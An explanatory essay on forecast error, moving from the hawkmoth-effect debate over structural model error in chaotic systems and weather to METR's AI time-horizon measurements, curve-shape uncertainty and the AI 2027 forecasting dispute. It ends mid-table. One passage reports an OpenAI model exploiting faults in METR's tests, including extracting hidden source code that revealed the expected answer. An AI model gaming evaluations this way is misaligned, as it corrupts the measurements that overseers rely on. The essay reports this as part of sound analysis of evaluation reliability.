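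Frigg and colleagues doubt that averaging the forecasts of many models, with more weight on the more plausible ones, can work in general. Nobody can list all the possible models or say how to spread probability over them without being arbitrary, and the models people write down may not include a correct one. Waiting helped in the pond example, where the two distributions had spread out and looked alike again by weeks 16 and 32, so the Freshman could at least describe the pond's long-run behaviour. But that depends on two similar rules having similar long-run behaviour, which Frigg and colleagues see no reason to expect in general, and on conditions staying the same, which the climate's do not.

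They suggest that the Freshman stop treating his model's output as probabilities. If he treats every outcome as having at least a 5% chance, only two customers still beat the casino. With a 10% floor one does, and with a 20% floor none do. The adjusted numbers are no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than 100%. With the 20% floor, an event his model puts at 95% stays there while its opposite rises from 5% to 20%, for a total of 115%. The excess is a rough measure of how little he trusts the model. Thompson and Smith similarly argue in *Escape from model land* that decisions hold up better when they rest on a best estimate of the real quantity than on the "optimal" output of an imperfect simulation.

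Frigg and colleagues do not want modellers to throw their models away. The Freshman can safely say that the population will stay between 0 and 1, and his equation gives a fair idea of why it swings about. He gets into trouble when he gives precise probabilities for narrow ranges on particular dates. They see the same ambition in UKCP09, a set of British climate projections that aimed to forecast, among other things, the temperature on the hottest day in central London in 2080. (They add that none of this casts doubt on human-caused climate change.)

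In meteorologists' terms, the Freshman's limit is practical, since the Senior succeeds with the same measurements. But he cannot overcome it by measuring the pond more carefully.

### The dispute over the hawkmoth effect

A result about one imaginary pond proves little about other systems, such as weather or climate, so Frigg and colleagues also offered a general argument based on structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small enough change to its equations changes its behaviour only a little. Almost every smooth flow in two dimensions is structurally stable, but such flows cannot be chaotic. Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that some systems in higher dimensions have no structurally stable system close to them. Frigg and colleagues infer that instability should be the default assumption, and that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction has to show that the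 model is stable. They argue that instability plausibly leads to bad probabilities, but admit that they know of no proof.

*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2018) rejects this argument. The paper points out that structural stability requires every model close enough to the original to behave almost as the original does. A system lacks structural stability if there is at least one model, at any distance from the original, however small, that behaves differently, and the difference may not be large. Chaos is a much stronger condition than a lack of structural stability, because almost every nearby starting state diverges exponentially. A system can therefore lack structural stability while nearly all the models close to it give excellent forecasts. The paper gives the solar system as an example. The modern definition of structural stability also includes no distances,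 so it cannot be used to calculate how soon a forecast will fail.

The fish pond does not illustrate the theorem either, because the standard definition applies only to rules that can run backwards. The logistic map can't, since populations of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84 the following week. The Freshman's forecasts still fail, even though the theorem does not cover this example.

Nabergall and colleagues' main objection to the example itself is that the two rules are not close in any useful sense. Frigg and colleagues judge closeness by the largest difference after one step. Nabergall and colleagues prove that adding any bounded function to a rule of this kind gives a new rule that passes that test, as long as the function's coefficient is small enough. They also found that Frigg and colleagues had used a slightly different formula in another paper and still reported a largest error of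 0.005, when it was really 0.04. Some of the infinitely many nearby rules will ruin a forecast and others will barely change it, so Nabergall and colleagues see no reason to treat the quartic rule as typical of the mistakes modellers make.

Part of this objection does not apply to the pond. Nabergall and colleagues warn that two curves can have similar values but very different slopes. Here the slopes differ by at most 0.08, on curves whose slope reaches 4, so the rules also pass the stricter test of having similar slopes. They also plot the correction for populations below 0 and above 1, where it becomes huge, but no pond can have such a population.

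It also takes less bad luck than they suggest for a single forecast to go wrong in a chaotic system. The model's error in one week is in effect an error in the starting state for the next, and chaos amplifies it like any other. Only an unusual kind of error would avoid this. But it does not follow that the model error will spoil the forecast sooner than the error in the starting data would have. Frigg and colleagues need that further claim to show that structural error is the real limit.

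Winsberg has argued against the hawkmoth effect in several papers with different co-authors. A related reply, *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022), treats the hawkmoth argument as an analogy between simple systems and working models, and questions whether the two are alike in the relevant ways. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, answer that the criticisms fail. They restate their position as a conditional claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can supply probabilities for decisions. This claim still relies on structural stability, the part of the argument that Nabergall and colleagues attacked most directly.

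Frigg and colleagues have shown that a structural error too small to notice over one step can make a whole probability distribution wrong, and that an ensemble of starting states does not reveal the problem. They have not shown that this is common, and no theorem on either side establishes how often or how quickly it happens. Nabergall and colleagues accept that it happens, and ask modellers to examine the evidence case by case. They report that in climate science and meteorology most small changes to a model, such as retuning its parameters, make little difference to its forecasts, but adding missing physics can make an enormous difference. For example, an atmospheric model that lacked the chemistry that occurs on the surface of polar clouds would not have produced the hole in the ozone layer from any starting state.

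### How the two errors grow

According to Vannitsem (2017), *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions*, an error in the starting state grows roughly exponentially, while model error at first grows as a power of time. Model error here means missing processes, crude formulas for processes too small for the model's grid, and numerical mistakes.

The error-growth equation that Zhang and colleagues used shows why, if m, the new error that the model adds each day, takes the place of b. With a again the growth rate of small errors, a forecast that starts with an error E₀ has, while its error stays small,

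E(t) = E₀ e^(at) + (m / a)(e^(at) − 1)

The first term comes from the starting error and is exponential from the outset. The second comes from the model. It starts at zero, and for the first day or so it is close to m × t, a straight line. Later, chaos amplifies the accumulated model error as well, and both terms grow at the same rate. (A real weather model has millions of variables, and its early growth is less tidy than this.)

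Model error eventually contributes more than the starting error if m / a exceeds E₀, that is, if the model adds more error during one characteristic growth time, 1/a, than the starting data contained. Lorenz's doubling time for small errors, 2.4 days, makes 1/a about 3.5 days. With a starting error of 1°C and a model that adds 0.2°C a day, m / a is 0.7°C and the starting error always contributes more. If the model adds 0.5°C a day, m / a is 1.7°C, and model error overtakes the starting error after three days and eventually accounts for almost two thirds of the total.

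The same comparison applies to the pond, where a starting uncertainty of about 0.004, doubling every week, would cover the whole range from 0 to 1 after eight weeks. The Freshman's and the Senior's forecasts would then both have been vague and would have largely agreed. Their distributions could separate completely only because both apprentices had measured the population more precisely than that. Structural error therefore does the most damage where the starting data are good. If the Freshman used a better instrument but kept his equation, his ensemble would become narrower without moving closer to the truth, and he would be more confident in the wrong answer.

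Short forecasts are also a poor test of a model's structure, because model error starts at zero. After two weeks, the Freshman's single forecast in the table was off by only 0.003.

### Which error is larger in weather forecasts

Nabergall and colleagues dispute the hawkmoth effect as a general law, but they largely agree with their opponents about the weather. They say it is well accepted in meteorology that structural error dominates the growth of forecast errors, and they cite a 2001 paper on model error by David Orrell, Leonard Smith and colleagues. Frigg and colleagues, who include Smith, cite the same paper. Nabergall and colleagues argue that forecasts could not have improved as fast as they have if models had not been the main problem. This argument is not strong on its own, since better observations would also have produced steady improvement, and they agree that some of the gain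 came from better observations.

Lorenz's 1982 paper compared the errors of real weather forecasts with the differences between runs of the same model from slightly different starting points. This comparison is more direct evidence that the model matters, though Orrell's 2002 paper suggests that the share of error due to the model depends on how forecasters measure the error.

Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck the eastern United States in October 2012, ECMWF's ensemble correctly predicted that it would come ashore near New York, while the US weather service's ensemble predicted that it would head out to sea. Both ensembles allowed for uncertainty in the starting state, so a New Yorker who relied on the American probabilities would have been in the Freshman's position. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that the difference between the models mattered more than uncertainty about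 the starting state. However, the two centres also prepare their starting data separately, so isolating the models' effect would require running each model from the other centre's starting state.

Zhang and colleagues instead emphasize that much better starting data would extend forecasts by up to five days. This does not contradict the claim that structural error dominates, because their twin experiments left structural error out.

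Their figures hint that model error now matters less, relative to starting error, than it did in Lorenz's day. With today's starting errors and a perfect model, their simulated forecasts were useful for about as long as ECMWF's real ones, which also suffer from model error. If the model still contributed as much error as it seems to have done in 1982, the real forecasts should fail noticeably sooner than the simulated ones. The comparison is rough because it rests on six starting dates and on ECMWF's own estimate of how uncertain its starting data are. If that estimate was too high, the perfect-model forecasts would look worse than they should.

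Errors in the model and errors in the starting data are also hard to separate in practice. A weather centre does not measure the atmosphere everywhere, so it estimates the starting state by correcting a short forecast with the available observations. Faults in the model therefore get into the starting data, and a better model improves that data even without new satellites. As a result, structural error may dominate for one decade, variable or storm but not for another.

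### What carries over to forecasts of AI

The pond example depends on chaos. A discrepancy of at most 0.005 a week became an error of 0.53 in eight weeks because the system kept doubling it. Most forecasts of AI capabilities use smooth growth curves, which don't amplify small errors this way. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% a month. Suppose the true path departs from this curve by half a percent each month, always in the same direction. The forecast is then off by 6% after one year and 13% after two, far less than the existing uncertainty about today's horizon. So a forecaster who uses such a curve need not worry that tiny mistakes in its form will cause a hawkmoth effect.

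Part of the argument applies even without chaos. A forecaster can draw thousands of pairs of starting horizons and doubling times at random, run each pair forward and report the spread of results as probabilities. If every run uses the same curve, the spread covers uncertainty about the starting level and the slope but not about the curve itself. The Freshman's 1,024 populations had the same limitation because they all followed his equation.

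Using the wrong curve to forecast AI progress can do harm even though nothing amplifies small errors, because the error in the curve's shape may itself be large. Curves with quite different shapes can fit the same few years of measurements about equally well, then diverge widely beyond the data.

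## How far errors in measuring today's AI shift a forecast

A forecaster who has chosen the right curve can still start it from the wrong point. On an exponential trend, this mistake moves the predicted date by a fixed number of months, however distant the target. Measurement error does more harm when it differs between older and newer AI systems, because the forecaster then gets the slope wrong too.

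### The date formula

A trend that starts from a horizon of H₀ and doubles every D months reaches a target H* after D × log₂(H* / H₀) months. Suppose that the measured horizon is k times the true one. The true starting value is H₀ / k, and the waiting time becomes

D × log₂(k × H* / H₀) = D × log₂(H* / H₀) + D × log₂(k)

The target, H*, appears only in the first term, so the error delays the date by D × log₂(k) whether H* is a week of work or a decade. At a doubling time of four months, an error of a factor of 2 delays the date by four months, and a factor of 10 delays it by about 13. The error stays the same size in months, whereas a small starting error in a weather forecast grows until it ruins the forecast.

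An error in the doubling time shifts the dates of later milestones more, because it applies to every doubling still to come. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours, it takes 3.8 doublings to reach 167 hours and 7.4 to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. If the doubling time is five months instead of four, the first date slips by 3.8 months and the second by 7.4. By contrast, halving the starting horizon delays both dates by four months, assuming a four-month doubling time.

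Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for OpenAI's o1 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's measure. o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of 167 hours. At a doubling time of 218 days, that gap would take 4.8 years to close. Halving the horizon would add 0.6 years to the wait, and doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

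### METR's error bars in months

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its time-horizon chart in May 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 6.5 times the lower, so if time horizons double every four months, forecasts starting from the two ends give dates about 11 months apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval is 5 to 66 hours, the gap is 15 months.

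These intervals overstate the uncertainty in a trend, because forecasters fit a line through many models and errors specific to one model partly average out. Other errors affect every model at once. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, for example, all the horizons would be too high. Such an error doesn't change the slope, which is why Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope more than the horizon of any single model.

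The treatment of cheating affected the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than statistical error did. METR (2026) caught the model exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lowest and highest estimates are at least 18 months apart. On the lowest estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost 16 months short of a 167-hour horizon, which it had already passed on the highest.

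METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It drew on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of the best existing systems. Weather centres similarly use a short forecast to help estimate today's weather. But a starting value inferred from the trend cannot also be evidence that the trend has continued.

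The longer tasks that METR introduced in November 2026 should help, though new models can outgrow a test suite quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of a newer OpenAI model on a different suite, which measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra came close to solving the whole suite, so its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. That is a factor of 7.5, only slightly wider than the interval for Mythos Preview, but it may be worth much more time. The researchers had expected this kind of horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade, or roughly one doubling a year. At that pace, a factor of 7.5 amounts to nearly three years. (Astra's result suggests that the real pace is faster.)

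### The sensitivity analysis of 2025

Kwa and colleagues also tested how far errors in their data moved the date at which the trend reaches 167 hours. They resampled the tasks, the AI models and the models' attempts. They varied the weighting of the tasks and a setting in the curve fit. They also multiplied the length of every task by a random factor, drawn from the spread of real human times. For each kind of error, they made 10,000 altered versions of the data and calculated a date from each.

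The forecast's central date was mid-2029, and the middle 80% of dates ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Much of that spread probably comes from uncertainty in the slope. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which produces a difference of 1.6 years over eight doublings. Random errors in task length made little difference because independent errors tend to cancel over many tasks. Kwa and colleagues did not include future changes in the trend or the gap between test tasks and real work, which they thought accounted for most of the uncertainty.

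They also calculated that if progress followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, the date could fall in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in that trend because it rested on only seven models, but progress since then has been closer to it than to the slower one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons double every four months from there, they will reach 167 hours in about May 2027, roughly two years before the central date. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, METR would have had to misjudge the horizons by a factor of about 11 to put the forecast off by two years.

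### Corrections and alternative analyses

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. The procedure that fitted each model's success curve penalized steep curves, which made all the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, equivalent to at most 1.3 months of progress.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake and tests other reasonable modelling choices. These choices matter most for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and therefore the fewest tasks hard enough to test its limits. The last column of this table applies the date formula with a four-month doubling time.

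| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Delay to the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours | none |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours | 1.7 months |
| Allow for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 2.6 months |
| Use only unpublished tasks | 7.2 hours | 3.0 months |
| Use only unpublished tasks and allow for noise | 5.3 hours | 4.7 months |

In the second row, the horizon falls even though the model does better. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

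The noise arises because people differ in speed. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be partly due to chance, and a model that solves those tasks gets too much credit. To correct for this, METR added extra noise to the data, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon without noise. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

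A model may have seen published tasks in training, so METR also measured time horizons without them. Most models' horizons barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that a few tasks simply have a large effect on the result.

The largest correction in the table delays the forecast date by less than five months. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these choices, often a factor of 2 in either direction. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47% and brings the date forward by one or two months.

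### When the error changes over time

The fixed shift depends on k being the same for old and new models. Suppose instead that measurements exaggerate the horizon by a factor that itself doubles every Dₖ months. The growth rates then add:

1 / D(measured) = 1 / D(true) + 1 / Dₖ

If the measured doubling time is four months and the factor by which measurements exaggerate doubles every year, the true doubling time is six months. Even if today's 12 hours is correct, 167 hours is then 23 months away instead of 15, and 2,000 hours is 44 months away instead of 30. The forecast error grows with lead time because the measurement error has become an error in a parameter, the doubling time.

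Kwa and colleagues found a likely case when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair jobs from public software projects. Using the time estimates supplied with the tasks, they found that horizons appeared to double every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They then timed people on four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, which took 33 minutes on average, although the analysis had assumed 4. Two tasks rated at one to four hours took an average of 132 minutes, against an assumed 120. The estimates for easy tasks therefore looked far too low, which lowered the horizons of weak models much more than those of strong ones. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon rose sixfold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

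METR's measurements have also had errors that differed between models. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This widened the gap between the older models and GPT-5 by one to two doublings, and the trend became steeper. The curve-fitting mistake that METR corrected in March had made growth look too fast by lowering the horizon estimates for weak models and raising those for strong ones. Noise in task lengths probably also makes growth look too fast, since METR found that it made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

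Other biases work in the opposite direction. METR calculates a task's length only from people who finished it, and on many of the longest tasks fewer than half did. Kwa and colleagues therefore thought METR might be underestimating how long the longest tasks take, and so how fast AI is progressing. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), METR adds that most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025.

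Saturation is a further problem because the old suite contains no task longer than 30 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, extends METR's trend to a 2,000-hour horizon, leaving out models that measure above 16 hours, as METR does. This rule excludes unreliable figures, but near the cutoff it also removes models that scored high by luck and keeps those that scored low by luck, which could make the trend look slower than it is.

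Testing AI systems on longer tasks would not remove all the uncertainty. The relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI is roughly steady over most of the present range, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay that way for longer tasks. If difficulty barely rises between, say, 30 and 167 hours, AI systems could progress from 30-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks very quickly.

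### The dispute over METR's human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's data on how long people take to complete its tasks are too poor to support any conclusion. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly from people it found through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it also offered bonuses for speed. When METR had contractors like these and its own engineers repair METR's software, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the main group of tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorised.

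The usual reply is that errors in level hardly matter on a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues wrote that even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10, in under a decade AI would be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. By the date formula, an error of that size shifts the forecast date by just under two years at a seven-month doubling time. METR's note on limitations adds that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that vary with task length would not change the doubling time much.

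Witkin replies that METR's times are not all wrong by the same factor. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did, but they couldn't do the one-minute tasks much faster. If so, the true doubling time is longer than the measured one.

The line from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, which has a doubling time of 4.7 months, gives a rough estimate of how far such errors shift a forecast. If all the measured horizons are five times too high, the date when the horizon reaches 167 hours moves back by 11 months. If GPT-4's figure is right and only Claude Opus 4.6's is five times too high, the doubling time becomes 6.8 months and the date moves back by about two years. Growth is still exponential in both cases, so the reply defends the trend's general shape, but it gives much less support to a forecast of a specific date.

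The little evidence available suggests that METR has overstated the length of short tasks the most, the opposite of the pattern Witkin proposes. If so, true growth has been faster than measured growth. Repairs that took METR's engineers five minutes took its contractors 14 to 19 times as long. The gap was smallest, about five times, on a repair that took the engineers 20 minutes. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. However, the comparison with the engineers covers only four repairs, all short.

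Unrealistic tasks raise the same question. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, such as those with unclear success criteria or a changing environment. But success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. A steady gap between the two would only shift the forecast date. However, none of their tasks scored above 8 on the 16-point messiness scale, and they thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

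As evidence that the gap is growing, Naam reports that between June and October 2026 the horizon on OpenAI's internal work, measured at 80% success, grew far more slowly than METR's trend implied. This record covers only four months at one company, but a growing gap is plausible because AI companies train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, and METR's older suite consists entirely of such tasks. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in November, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. That result shows a gap at one point in time. METR would have to repeat such tests on later models to find out whether the gap is widening, which would mean that the measured doubling time is too short.

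## How the choice of model changes an AI forecast

Mistakes in measuring today's AI usually move a forecast date by months, while the choice of curve can move it by years or result in no date at all. A wrong curve is also harder to notice than a measurement mistake, because it may stay close to the right curve for a year or more before diverging.

### How fast each kind of error grows

On a logarithmic chart, where each step up is one doubling of the time horizon, a smooth trend looks roughly like this for the first few years:

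h(t) = h₀ + g t + ½ c t²

Here h(t) is the height of the trend in doublings after t years, h₀ is its height today, g is the number of doublings a year, and c is the curvature, or how much g rises each year. A plain exponential is a straight line on this chart, so c is zero. If the forecaster gets the level, slope and curvature wrong by δh₀, δg and δc, the forecast is wrong by

δh₀ + δg t + ½ δc t²

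doublings. An error in the level stays constant, an error in the slope grows in proportion to lead time, and an error in the curvature grows with its square. Suppose that a forecaster assumes a fixed doubling time of four months. The table shows the factor by which the forecast horizon would be wrong in three cases.

| Mistake | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's horizon is off by a factor of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
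| The true doubling time is five months | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| The true pace rises by half a doubling a year, every year | 1.2 | 2 | 16 |

The first row is an initial-condition error and the second is a parameter error. The third is a structural error because a plain exponential has no c to adjust. If the forecaster's equation did include c, a wrong value for it would be a parameter error. The structural error is the smallest of the three after one year and by far the largest after four.

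### Four curves from one starting point

Suppose that the best AI system has a horizon of 12 hours today and that the target is 2,000 hours, about a working year. The target is 7.4 doublings away. A forecaster might use any of these curves:

- The horizon doubles every four months. It reaches the target in 30 months.
- The horizon doubles every 207 days, the figure that Kwa and colleagues estimated for 2019 to 2025. It reaches the target in 50 months.
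- The first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon reaches the target in 22 months.
- The horizon doubles every four months at first but levels off at 1,000 hours. It never reaches the target.

The first two curves have the same form and differ only in a parameter. The third and fourth have forms of their own. In the third, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, so the first n of them take

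4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total stays below 40 months however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite at month 40. Forecasters call any curve that grows faster than an exponential superexponential, but most such curves never become infinite. The fourth curve is S-shaped:

H(t) = 1,000 / (1 + 82.3 × 2^(−t/4))

with t in months. The table gives the horizon in hours on each curve.

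| Months from now | Doubles every 4 months | Each doubling 10% quicker | Levels off at 1,000 hours | Doubles every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 18 |
| 8 | 48 | 52 | 46 | 27 |
| 12 | 96 | 125 | 89 | 41 |
| 24 | 768 | 4,980 | 437 | 139 |
| 36 | 6,144 | 45 million | 861 | 471 |

New data correct a wrong doubling time faster than a wrong curve shape. The three curves that start with a four-month doubling time are nearly the same for the first year. At month 12 the highest is only 1.4 times the lowest, whereas METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview alone spanned a factor of 6.5. If the accelerating curve is right, the target is then only ten months away, and a forecaster still could not be sure that it is right. By contrast, the 207-day curve is less than half as high as the four-month one after a year, so a few new models would probably be enough to tell them apart.

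### Why past data do not settle the shape

Forecasters have several years of past results, but they can adjust each curve's parameters to fit them. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data tested how strongly the results support any one curve shape. It estimated each task's difficulty, each AI system's ability and the trend in ability together, whereas METR fits the trend in a separate step. The data ran up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

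The analyst tried four shapes for the growth of ability on a logarithmic scale: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic and a power law, which both bend upwards; and a curve that levels off. All four fitted almost equally well, with Brier scores of about 0.067. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted chance of success and the result, so always guessing 50% would score 0.25. A second test scored each model on results left out of the fitting. The scores differed by about six points at most, which the analyst considered too little to choose between the models.

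The forecasts differed much more. An equal mixture of the two upward-bending curves gave an average date of about April 2031 for reaching a horizon of 125 years of human work at 80% success. The levelling curve almost never reached a horizon of even one month. Choosing between these forecasts depends on what the forecaster believed about the curve's shape before looking at the data.

The reanalysis also showed that the level of the horizon matters little by comparison. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, and a typical deviation was equivalent to making a task 4.7 times longer. "80% success" can therefore mean 80% success on a task of average difficulty for its length or on a task picked at random. The first reading gives a horizon roughly ten times longer than the second, but it makes the forecast date only about ten months earlier for the upward-bending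 curves and about 1.7 years earlier for the straight line.

A METR researcher objected that the reanalysis left out older models. METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and he expected that a straight line and a slightly upward-bending curve would fit the full period best. The analyst then refitted all four shapes to the longer record, and still none fit clearly better than the others. Their scores were within about three points of each other, and none of the smooth curves fit a kink in the trend around 2024 well. More years of data help only if the same process produced all of them. If progress changed in 2024, the earlier results describe an older trend, and a forecaster needs a line with a break in it. The analyst did not fit such a line, and it would not show when the next break will come.

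### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group supported the story with a forecasting model that estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. In June a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), who both worked on *AI 2027*, replied in December with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

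The simpler version of the model extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes with a doubling time of about 4.5 months, and Lifland put a 45% probability on a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The model also assumed that research would speed up as AI improved. Each simulation drew most of its numbers at random from ranges the forecasters had chosen, but the 15-minute starting point and the 10% reduction were fixed.

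Fixing the reduction in doubling time at 10% hid a large parameter error. In the 12-hour example, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 25 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, 22 months at 10%, and 19 months at 15%. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite varies much more, from month 80 at 5% to month 40 at 10% and month 27 at 15%, so the percentage matters more for more distant targets. Lifland later used a range of values for the reduction.

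Titotal's broader objection was to the curve itself. To show how little the data supported it, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, each with three adjustable numbers. They fit almost equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months. Titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, whose dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit well on their own blog.

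The starting horizon has an odd effect on the AI 2027 curve. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before, the horizon becomes infinite after

D / (1 − r)

months, which with the AI 2027 numbers is 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in this formula. Leaving out the speed-up from AI research, the curve goes from 15 minutes to a month of work (167 hours) in 28 months. If it started from 15 nanoseconds, a value 60 billion times smaller, it would still get there in 45 months. On a plain exponential with the same doubling time, the smaller start would delay the date by more than 13 years. For titotal, a forecast that hardly responds to how capable AI is today was a sign that something was wrong with the curve.

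Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that forecasters should not change the starting horizon alone. In their view, the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI is, not on the date. A less capable AI would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer, so a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the doubling time.

This answers the 15-nanosecond case, but it doesn't address measurement error. If METR found that every horizon it has published is twice the true value, today's horizon would be 6 hours instead of 12, but the observed doubling time would still be four months. On the accelerating curve, the forecast date for a 2,000-hour horizon would then be less than two months later. If AI were really half as capable and still on the original curve, the delay would be 4.4 months. In both cases, an error in today's level matters little compared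 with an error in D or r.

The argument for using such a curve is mostly conceptual. Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that an AI that could do everything human programmers can do would succeed at tasks of every length, so its horizon would be infinite, which a plain exponential never reaches. They tested the idea by imagining human programmers sped up 100 times. If a programmer has a 2% chance of completing some very long task, 100 independent attempts would raise the chance to 87%, provided the programmer could tell which attempt had worked. They add that very long tasks depend mainly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less new ability than going from one minute to two.

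Titotal doubted that the horizon could grow so quickly. With the original numbers, it would rise from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, even without any speed-up from AI research. A company could hardly collect much new data, buy many more chips or train a new model in that time, so it is unclear what would produce the improvement.

Even if horizons eventually become infinite, we still don't know when the curve starts to bend. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that growth could stay close to exponential until late in the process, though they think this less likely. Lifland guessed that the bend becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. AI systems were far below that level at the time of the dispute, so the data both sides were fitting contained almost no direct evidence about the bend. When Lifland estimated how hard each doubling should be without looking at what his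 estimates implied for the curve, the results suggested that the 10% curve accelerates too early.

Titotal also found a fault that Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted. The model multiplied the pace of research by 1.1 at the start of the forecast and by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed, and interpolated between the two. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code gave 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1.87. Titotal found the problem by running the model backwards. For 2022 it gave a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. Better parameters could not have fixed this, because by titotal's calculation, fitting both 2022 and 2025 would have required a superhuman coder to speed up research by only 17%.

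Correcting this formula moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. Together with other corrections from two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, and from the forecasters themselves, it moved the median on Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The 27-month shift came entirely from corrections to the model, not from changes in AI, and it is larger than the effect of any correction METR has made to its measurements.

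The two sides still disagree about whether anyone should act on a model like this. Titotal thinks people should not base important decisions on a model that lacks strong theory or evidence, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept the advice about plans but point out that people still have to make decisions that depend on the date, such as whether to start a law degree. They think using intuition and a flawed model is better than using intuition alone.

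### What the successor model changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model with the *AI Futures Model*. In both models, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with software improvements that make training more efficient. The old model treated labour as the only source of those improvements. In the new one, they also depend on the computing power available for experiments, so a slowdown in chip production would slow software progress too.

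With Lifland's central parameters, the predicted date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the original AI 2027 model to December 2031. The AI Futures Project gives a rough breakdown of this five-year shift. The last column classifies each change by type of error.

| Change | Added delay | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how fast the horizon grows | 1 year | Parameter |
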